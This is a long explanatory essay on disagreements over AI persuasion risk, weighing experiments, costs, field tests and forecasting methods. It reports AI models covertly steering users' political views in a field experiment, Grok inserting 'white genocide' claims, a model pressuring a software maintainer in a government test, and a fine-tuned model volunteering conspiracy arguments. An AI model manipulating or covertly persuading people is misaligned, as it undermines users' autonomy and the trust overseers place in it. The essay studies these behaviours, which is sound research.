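The published comparison takes its advertising cost from the bottom row and its chatbot cost from the top row. Using the same row for both would probably bias the comparison against chatbots, since a person who chooses to have a conversation is more attentive than one waiting for a video to start. But even if recruited chatbot conversations keep their full effect, advertisements are cheaper if they keep more than about 2% of theirs, and the median expert expected them to keep 14%.

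The last column shows the effect of cheap exposure. Running the AI model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, and almost all the other spending went on finding people. If voters were already talking to the chatbot, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a factor of roughly 50 to 75. Better arguments would reduce it much less. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that models from 2025 were 1.5 to just over 2 times as persuasive as campaign advertisements. That is a real change from the earlier result, but doubling the effect only halves the cost, and they did not re-estimate the cost of exposure. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. Some content reaches hundreds of times more people than the typical item, but a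 message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average.

The other obstacle in 2025 was reaching enough people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and chatbots could have persuaded an estimated 5,500 voters among them. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might have persuaded 57,000. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but that they could as more people used chatbots.

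### Election influence

Those costs are part of the most familiar account of persuasion harm, in which a campaign or a foreign government uses AI to win votes. Sceptics mainly doubt that AI would reach many voters, because people seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and only 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

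A small share of conversations can still involve a much larger share of people. If someone has 200 conversations a year and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be. The true figure is surely lower, because these conversations must be concentrated among people who like politics. Defenders of this account can also answer that campaigns can start conversations with voters themselves. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

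Even if AI can reach enough people to change votes, a catastrophe also requires a close election and a winner who does something far worse than the loser would have done. The calculation by Chen and colleagues covers persuading voters but not these further conditions. A person who trusts courts and later elections to correct a bad result can therefore accept all of its numbers and still put the chance of catastrophe well below 1%.

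### Gradual damage to collective reasoning

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) described a slower process that does not depend on a decisive election. People might spend much of their time with AI companions and rely on AI assistants to filter their news. Ideologies whose followers are pressed to convert others and shut out criticism already tend to spread, but they lose many followers and many of those followers' children. Persuasive AI could help such ideologies keep these followers and their children. Society might then split into groups that cannot cooperate, or settle into a stable dictatorship, and in either case it would handle other dangerous technologies badly.

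Sceptics doubt the first step, that AI can change people's important beliefs so thoroughly. Barnes presents their case. Political canvassing has small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so they should be hard to manipulate in a short conversation with a stranger. She adds that past alarms about declining public reasoning have mostly been wrong.

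She answers that persuasion has been limited by the supply of human time. An opinionated spouse has years to change someone's mind, compared with a canvasser's few minutes on the doorstep. If an AI companion had as much influence as a charismatic spouse, and somebody else chose its opinions, we could learn little about the danger from the small effects of brief contact. An experiment with one conversation can't test this, and even an eight-week experiment may be too short.

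The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Barnes had focused on exotic possibilities and neglected ordinary ones that were bad enough. He imagined that by 2026 AI would make censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any unusually charming chatbots. Ideologies with access to the tools would gain followers and become more dogmatic. This scenario requires only a moderate improvement in persuasion, so it avoids the step that sceptics attack most. It depends instead on how much censorship and propaganda influence the spread of ideas, compared with personal conversation or contact with reality. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no well-developed model of this and asked for research on it. The experiments by Chen, Velez and their colleagues did not measure the cost of censorship.

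Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, has challenged a later step. He argued in a podcast interview that an AI system trying to persuade someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as intelligent and would work like a spam filter. In Barnes's account, the assistant itself is the danger, because its owner trusts it to choose what they see. LeCun and Barnes could agree about how capable assistants will become and still disagree about the risk if they differ on who will control them.

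### A biased chatbot that millions already use

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. A more careful insider might change a popular chatbot's instructions so that it favoured one side only slightly, and only where politics came up naturally. In this account, exposing people to the messages costs almost nothing, so the lower figures in the right-hand column of the cost table would seem to apply.

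Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's views over weeks of use. After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, they were randomly divided into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that covertly argued against each person's existing view of a universal basic income. The other two groups used an unmodified version, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly income by 21 points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive three-question measure, the covert effect was a little under a tenth of the open one.

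Limited reach explains only part of that difference. Being assigned to the biased chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. The people it reached moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, so the average effect across everyone assigned to it was about a tenth as large. The covert message was weaker partly because it was brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many persuasive passages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A forecaster who multiplied the 21-point effect by the share of people reached would have overestimated the shift, predicting more than 10 points, because the calculation ignores how much weaker the covert message was.

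Sceptics therefore doubt that persuasion can be both strong and hidden. Even the restrained version made users rate the chatbot as more biased and left them less willing to keep using it, although they used it as much as the control group did during the study. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would be easier to catch. Outsiders could detect this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

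Defenders can reply that a determined company would do more than edit a chatbot's instructions. It could train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try, and its users might have trusted the chatbot for years instead of four weeks. Recent presidential elections have also been decided by margins of under three points in the closest states, so a one-point effect, if real, could change the result. The researchers accept that effects this size could matter in a close election. But they chose a subject on which few Americans hold firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated campaign.

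### Counting the obstacles or assuming them overcome

Two people can agree on how likely each step towards harm is and still give very different estimates of the risk, because one of them deliberately leaves some steps out. Suppose both think there is a 2% chance that someone will run a powerful covert persuasion campaign on a national scale, and a 50% chance of serious harm if that happens. Asked how dangerous AI persuasion is, one may answer 1%, the unconditional probability, which accounts for the obstacles to running such a campaign, while the other may answer 50%, the probability conditional on someone overcoming them.

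Conditional and unconditional estimates are useful for different decisions. An engineer deciding how strong a safeguard should be needs to know what happens if an attacker gets through, while a government comparing AI with pandemics needs an estimate that also includes how likely that is. Presenting the two as rival estimates of the same thing is misleading. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey of eight researchers, who tended to base low ratings of persuasion dangers on the barriers but seemed to assume, when they gave high ratings, that the barriers had already failed.

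Persuasion experiments encourage the conditional reading because the researchers ensure that the conversation takes place. The cost comparison by Chen and colleagues mixes the two readings, since it heavily discounts the effect of advertisements for real-world conditions but does not discount that of chatbots. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and 30% each for an influential companion and an influential assistant. These figures, which she called "very made-up", assume about $100 million of dedicated effort. They are estimates of what would be technically possible. The chance of harm also depends on whether anyone makes that effort and how society responds.

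Overall, she judged persuasion to be "maybe 10x smaller" a threat than the standard failure of alignment, in which AI systems seek power against their developers' wishes. But she suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling that failure would involve society-wide persuasion. If the total risk from such failures were 10%, she could report a persuasion risk of 1% or 2.5% without changing her beliefs, depending on whether she counted the overlap.

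### What podcast guests disagree about

If differences over causes and forecasts matter as much as these examples suggest, they should show up when people argue about AI in public. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for them in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews often feature AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined their work. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment. They also added premises that a guest seemed to assume without stating.

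The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, which gave 9,182 pairs after they removed cases of one person on both sides. In 82% of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. For these, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. In the average pair, the roots divided as follows:

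| Type of root disagreement | Share of roots | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5–6% |

The guests talked about present facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively little. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely, both consider human extinction unacceptable and broadly agree on what current systems can do. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

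Despite their small share, definitions may still cause trouble in disputes over persuasion, because "persuasion risk" lacks the fairly settled meaning of "existential risk". The method also counts a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, so it may miss disputes in which people use one phrase to mean different things. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI and human relationships, a debate close to the worry about emotional dependence on chatbots, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other. Values and definitions also seemed more prominent there, though the sample was too small to be sure.

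Podcast guests are not a representative sample of informed people, and most of the paired speakers never responded to each other. A conversation between them might have cleared up some of the differences and exposed new ones. The models may also have misread what speakers left unsaid. This matters most for definitions and values, because guests left about 40% of each implicit. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements into types.

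The percentages also count disagreements without measuring how much each one changes anyone's estimate of the risk. Two guests might disagree about a dozen forecasts that hardly affect their estimates. Their disagreement about a single causal question, such as whether society can recover from a failure, might explain why one estimates 0.1% and the other 25%.

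## The same experiments given different weight

The podcast guests disagreed relatively little about present facts, and the same seems true of people who study AI persuasion. Few of them doubt that a chatbot told to change someone's mind about a political question can often do so, at least for long enough that the change shows up in a questionnaire. They disagree about how far this result applies outside the experiment, so the same studies can look like near-proof of a danger or like very weak evidence.

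### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest set of results, from three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved the average rating by 10.5 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by nearly 12. When participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model, the average moved by only 6.9 points.

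The researchers then looked for what makes a model more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, which is weak support for the fear of propaganda tailored to each voter. The further training that developers give a finished model mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers estimated that all the methods combined would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start.

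These gains came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking of 466,769 claims found 81% accurate, but instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, since one model that the researchers told to invent information made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making a great many claims, which is still a problem for anyone mainly worried about false beliefs.

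Hause Lin and colleagues studied elections directly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They tested 12 models across three elections and also concluded that facts and evidence made the models more persuasive. To compare AI with campaign advertisements, however, they used advertising effects from earlier experiments with different participants.

Chen and colleagues made that comparison within the first of two experiments in 2025, which together had 19,145 participants. Some people discussed university tuition for illegal immigrants with one of four recent models, while others watched a human advocate argue for it in a 30-to-60-second video. The conversations raised the share who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The team's earlier study, with older models, had found no consistent difference. Anthropic's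 Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least.

A reader who expects AI persuasion to keep improving will notice how quickly that result changed. A more cautious reader will notice that the typical chatbot wrote 614 words while the advocate spoke for a minute at most, and that the researchers measured opinions only once, right afterwards. The comparison on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker still because a technical fault left the video blank. The researchers instead used an advertising effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

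The two teams also disagree about why AI persuades. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions as the British researchers and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. Forecasts of future persuasion that assume more facts always mean more influence therefore rest on a mechanism nobody has firmly established.

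### Competing with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Sceptics can fairly cite this result, but it describes older technology. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Nearly half of the participants came from the earlier study by Chen's team, so the pooled figure depends heavily on that team's methods.

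The results also varied widely between studies. In one of the seven, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed paid human persuaders at influencing people who were taking a quiz. The humans were ordinary online workers, so the study did not test how AI would do against skilled persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much harder test, with 6,923 people on the receiving end. The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for a second attempt, after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. On the 0–100 scale, they and the others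 had these effects:

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 laypeople and debaters was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. The main reason seems to be volume. The AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

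The advantage also held in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on other behaviour, including signing real petitions. But effects on opinions can be uncorrelated with effects on actions, so a model that is unusually good at changing survey answers may not be unusually good at getting people to act.

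### How the choice of measure changes the result

Some alarming figures result more from how researchers counted than from what the AI did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists "successful persuasion" rates of 82.2% to 98.8% for ten recent models. Someone who read only those figures might conclude that AI can now talk almost anyone into almost anything.

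The ten models were trying to persuade another AI model, and any shift in the intended direction counted as success. The report attributes the high success rates partly to training that makes models too willing to agree with whoever is talking to them. Further training cut the average shift in one small model by 62%, so the results depend heavily on how compliant the listener is. Success rates are also a poor guide to the size of the effect. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest rate, 82.2%, but produced a larger average shift than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which had a rate of 95.5%.

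If the same rule were applied to humans, it would count some people as persuaded when they weren't. People who rate a statement twice on a scale of 0 to 100 often give slightly different answers. If those changes were random, about half of the people whose answers changed would count as persuaded.

The results of even careful experiments come in units that are easy to confuse. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about a universal basic income moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's range. The researchers got the 21-point figure for the same conversation by treating one of the questions as a vote. Many people had evidently been close to the line between supporting the policy and not supporting it. The 20.3 points in the immigration experiment are a change in the share of supporters, while the 10 to 12 points in the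 large British study are a change in an average rating, so the larger number does not mean that the newer models were twice as persuasive.

Whether a model tries to persuade people is a separate question from whether it succeeds. In a UK government test in July 2026, a model tried and failed to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, which shows willingness but not effectiveness. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) deliberately measured only willingness. They trained a small model on truthful arguments about harmless subjects. Without being told to persuade, it then argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of test conversations about them, up from 23% before the training. The users were simulated, so no real person's beliefs could change.

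### The case for discounting the experiments

Sceptics can accept every result with human participants and still doubt that we can learn much from them about elections. Their strongest evidence comes from real campaigns. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an analysis of 49 field experiments, which test campaign methods on voters in their ordinary lives. In general elections, contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects. In another 59 experiments, political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Professional campaigns have spent decades and enormous sums trying to change votes, so a new method that appears to move opinion by 10 or 20 points should arouse some suspicion. Kalla is familiar with the newer evidence, since he also worked on both of the Chen studies and on the field experiment with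 Velez.

One reply is that a leaflet or a brief phone call has little in common with a long conversation about a person's own reasons. Field experiments have found that extended conversations with canvassers can produce lasting changes in political attitudes. Campaigns could seldom hold many of these conversations because each one takes up a worker's time, and AI largely removes that limit. This reply is good when the subject is a policy or a prejudice, but weaker for a presidential election, where most voters already know what they think of the candidates.

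Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argue more broadly in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, their assessment of generative AI and elections, that current fears are overblown. In September 2026 Simon called AI a "worryingly-good persuader" in the title of an article but still advised against panic. Velez and colleagues cite that article for the point that everyday use may offer few opportunities for persuasion.

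People who are more worried can answer that this describes how people use chatbots now, and that habits are changing. The subject matters too. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about 11 times the share for elections and voting alone. A company that wanted to change views on taxation would have far more opportunities than one that wanted to promote a candidate. No one can tell from such figures what people will ask chatbots in 2030, so part of this disagreement is about how people's habits will change.

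The experiments support the sceptics on attention. At 294 words a reply, an AI that replies six times writes nearly 1,800 words of political argument. If its advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, it depends on people being willing to read them all. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes this dependence as perhaps the most important limit on its findings. Participants could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their pay, yet they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. That is decent evidence that people will continue a political conversation once they are in one, but because participants were paid to take part, it is very little evidence that people would start one unprompted.

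Sceptics also object that the participants are paid volunteers who may give researchers the answers they seem to want. Velez and colleagues collected some incidental evidence on this. While preparing their study, they tested a single persuasive conversation about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. Opinions moved by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. When registered voters recruited by email had a similar conversation at the end of the main experiment, their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. The conversations and samples differed in other ways, but many persuasion experiments recruit through Prolific and may overstate the effect on ordinary voters by a factor of about two. The voters in this study were not typical either, since only 4,423 of the 4.97 million people invited enrolled.

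A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes the longest follow-up so far, in which 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. So some of the AI's effect on opinion was genuine, but about 85% of the total effect disappeared. Two points is a lot to retain from a conversation of about 14 minutes, but a campaign would need to reach many people, or talk to them shortly before they vote.

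*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Some of the 3,208 American participants read it before talking with a chatbot. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%) and had no significant effect on trust in AI generally. Also revealing which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. A sceptic will conclude that a few sentences can remove about half of the danger. A worried reader will reply that the other half remains, and that anyone using AI to manipulate people has no reason to display the warning.

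### What the field experiment adds

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best direct test of whether the laboratory results hold up in practice, because it measured the effects of covert persuasion and open conversation in the same pool of voters. Covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. If covert messages gradually wore down people's resistance, opinions should have drifted further as the weeks passed, but the weekly surveys showed no such trend.

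The effect was larger among participants whose conversations had recently given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income. Among the roughly one quarter who had such a conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, it was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall average of 0.034. Among those who had one in the final week, it was 0.059. This pattern would make sense if each brief mention had a small effect that faded within days. The researchers caution against a causal interpretation, since people with recent openings may already have differed from the others.

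Sceptics can take the experiment as confirmation that survey experiments exaggerate the danger, while people on the other side can point out that the open conversation worked very well on registered voters. The small covert effect was not obvious beforehand, since the researchers had expected nearly every participant in the covert group to encounter the subject at least once, and far fewer did. The result should therefore lower estimates of what a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions can achieve. It has much less bearing on campaigns that openly start conversations with voters.

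### How the same studies produce different probabilities

Likelihood ratios, the factors by which evidence multiplies a person's odds, make this kind of disagreement precise. Suppose two readers both start with a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that AI conversations could shift a country's opinion by several points in ordinary life. They then read a laboratory study that found a large effect.

Both readers think such a study would find a large effect 90% of the time if the claim were true. The first reader trusts laboratory results and thinks a large effect would appear only 9% of the time if the claim were false, so the study is 10 to 1 evidence in favor of the claim. The second reader thinks paid participants in an arranged conversation would show a large effect 60% of the time even if AI had little influence in ordinary life, which makes the same study only 1.5 to 1 evidence.

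They can agree about everything in the paper and about what AI would do if the claim were true. They differ only about how often experiments mislead, and the record of real campaigns is the main reason to think that they often do. If each further study is independent of the others, the readers' estimates separate quickly:

| Studies read | Reader who trusts the laboratory | Reader who doubts it |
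|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Two | 50% | 2.2% |
| Three | 91% | 3.3% |
| Five | 99.9% | 7.1% |

After five studies, the first reader's odds have grown by a factor of 100,000 and the second reader's by about 7.6. Their odds now differ by a factor of more than 13,000, although they started with the same belief and read the same papers.

The first reader is almost certainly mistaken, because the studies are not independent. Most of them paid participants, arranged the conversation, left out any opposing voice and measured opinions immediately afterwards. If one of these features inflates the effect in one study, it probably inflates it in the others too.

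Suppose, to simplify, that every study finds a large effect if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the first reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the usual design always produces large effects and a 90% chance that it never does. A large effect in the first study is then 10 to 1 evidence for the claim, as before. But if the claim is false, that result means the design always produces large effects, so the next four studies would find them too. Those four results are equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so they add no evidence. The five studies together are still 10 to 1 evidence, and the first reader should stop at 9.2%.

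The doubter, who sees a two-thirds chance that the design is flawed, should stop at 1.5%. The readers' odds then differ by a factor of 6.7 instead of 13,000. In this example, most of the gap came from counting one piece of evidence five times, and little of it from different views about laboratories.

Real studies fall between these extremes because they don't all share the same weaknesses. The ten-month follow-up makes it less likely that participants were only being polite, and the donations make it less likely that they were only moving a slider on a survey. Registered voters recruited by email are at least a different group from Prolific's regular participants. Each of these checks should get its own likelihood ratio. Another Prolific survey with a newer model would show whether the technology had improved, but would hardly help settle whether the results apply outside the laboratory.

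Doubters can make the opposite mistake by deciding that each check is worthless after seeing its result. They might dismiss the donations because the sums were small, the follow-up because the effect had shrunk, and the voter sample because so few people enrolled. A doubter who thinks laboratory effects are mostly artificial should have been somewhat surprised that any effect remained after ten months.

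### Measurements that would narrow the gap

The most useful experiment would involve people who weren't paid to take part. A campaign on a local ballot question could choose voters at random, have an AI system text them, and compare their opinions several weeks later with those of voters who got no texts. The comparison would have to include everyone chosen for texting, even those who never replied. An average shift of two points in that whole group would be strong evidence that laboratory effects carry over to real campaigns, while a shift close to zero, in a trial large enough to detect one point, would be equally strong evidence that they don't.

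Researchers could also have two equally capable systems argue opposite sides to the same person. If the effects mostly cancelled out, the danger would depend on one side having better AI or better access to voters. If the first system to reach someone kept most of its advantage, reaching people first would matter more than the quality of the system.

Measuring the effect of repeated contact would take a longer experiment. The ten-month follow-up measured the remaining effect of a single conversation, and the covert messages in the field experiment were too brief to show how persuasive a trusted assistant could be through regular, substantial discussions. An experiment could give consenting participants one such discussion a month for a year. If each had a lasting effect of two points and the effects added up, the total would be 24 points, but if each only replaced the fading effect of the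 last, the total would stay near two.

Researchers also know little about what AI persuasion replaces. Someone who spends ten minutes with a partisan chatbot might otherwise have spent them watching partisan television, in which case the net effect could be small even if the chatbot is persuasive. Records of what people read and watched before and after they started using a chatbot would help, especially if researchers also asked them the same opinion questions throughout.

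These results would bring the two readers closer to agreement only if both had written down their expectations in advance. Before the ballot trial, each could state how probable a shift of at least two points would be if AI persuasion works in ordinary life, and how probable it would be if it doesn't. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, determines how strongly such a shift would count as evidence, so neither reader could later dismiss the result as worthless.

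## Different starting beliefs and different trust in argument

Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio of an experiment's result can still disagree widely about the claim it tests if they started from different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI persuasion will wreck a large democracy, and a more worried person gives 1 in 5. Both then see a result that they agree is 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The worried person's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%.

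Both have updated correctly. Their odds still differ by a factor of 250, but the gap in percentage points has grown from 20 to 70. The sceptic would need evidence 250 times as strong to reach 71% too, though an observer might wrongly conclude that the sceptic had ignored the evidence.

### Slow change or displacement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two starting points among the forecasters who worked together in 2023. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the example of large mammals, many of which died out when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents. On that view, our prospects are grim once AI is much more capable than we are.

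Both views draw on real history, but neither fits AI very well. Humans have survived for a long time, but never alongside something more intelligent than themselves. Mammoths had no control over how humans developed, whereas people design AI systems and can test them before release. Many less intelligent species, including rats and chickens, have also grown in number since humans became dominant, though chickens often live in poor conditions.

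An online commenter on the project listed things that have never existed, including very deadly technology that is cheap to copy and supply chains that run without people. A sceptic can take their absence as a sign that catastrophe is hard to cause, while a worried person can see it as a protection that AI might remove.

### What to compare AI persuasion with

A base rate depends on which past events a forecaster counts as similar. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), two Princeton computer scientists describe a spectrum from easy choices to hard ones. At the easy end, car insurers can choose among several sets of past drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% as a result. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal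 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction caused by AI beyond the hard end of the spectrum, because no past event resembles it closely enough to base an estimate on.

The obvious precedents for AI persuasion are radio, television, and social media, each of which people feared would give a few broadcasters or companies control of public opinion. Suppose a forecaster decides that none of the three led to catastrophe. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate from very few cases, adds one imaginary case that ended in catastrophe and one that didn't. That makes one catastrophe in five cases, so the forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe from AI persuasion at 20%.

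Another forecaster might treat each medium in each of 50 countries as a separate case. The rule then turns no catastrophes in 150 cases into a probability of 1 in 152, or 0.7%. Someone else might say that radio did lead to catastrophe, since the Nazi government relied on it heavily and a Rwandan station incited killing during the genocide of 1994. That makes one catastrophe in three cases, which the rule turns into 40%. These forecasters could agree about everything AI can do and still start with probabilities almost two orders of magnitude apart. The 0.7% is probably the least trustworthy figure, because the effects of television in 50 countries are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

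People who are more worried reject the comparison. A radio broadcast could not answer a listener's objections, whereas an AI system can hold a private conversation with each of millions of people. These people might instead compare AI systems to con artists or cult recruiters, who sometimes changed a person's life completely but could only work on a few people at a time. Or they might say that nothing in the past is similar enough.

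Counting the harm that AI has already done doesn't resolve the disagreement. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to past deaths from AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from today's technology. A count of elections that chatbots have already decided would have the same limitation.

### How far to trust a long argument

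A forecaster without a usable base rate has to rely more on theory, and the groups in the 2023 project also differed in how much they trusted it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting, but said they would change their minds if real systems showed dangerous capabilities that the theory predicts.

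Different trust in argument is a separate cause of disagreement from different priors, and it works much like the dispute over laboratory experiments. Two people with the same prior may both find no mistake in a ten-page argument that AI companions will gradually destroy independent judgment. If one of them has seen many clever predictions fail, that person will still barely change their estimate, and needn't be able to identify the faulty step.

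Commenters on the project argued over whether this is a real difference in outlook. One suspected the worried group of special pleading unless it also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. The first commenter accepted this but didn't think it helped the worried side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong regardless of why people need them. The commenter added that philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that never persuade the rest of the field. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than others, which would be more useful to know.

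It is also unclear which side's argument depends on more steps. The worried participants began the summary of their own position by saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If safety depends on eight independent conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is only 43%. Multiplying probabilities in this way can make either safety or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which one is described as needing many steps. AI persuasion can be described either way. A would-be dictator has to overcome a series of obstacles, but a healthy democracy also needs honest AI companies, alert users and competent regulators, year after year.

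### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by counting similar past events, deriving the number from a reliable theory, or offering a personal judgment. The first two methods work for asteroid strikes, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. They call the published estimates for AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because neither method works there, which leaves only personal judgment.

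Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a government owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts their freedom, especially if the restrictions burden particular groups, such as companies that benefit from freely available AI models. Even an intelligent person's guess isn't such a reason. They therefore want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

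One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. They answer a related point by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a respectable principle for deciding who must justify their position, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

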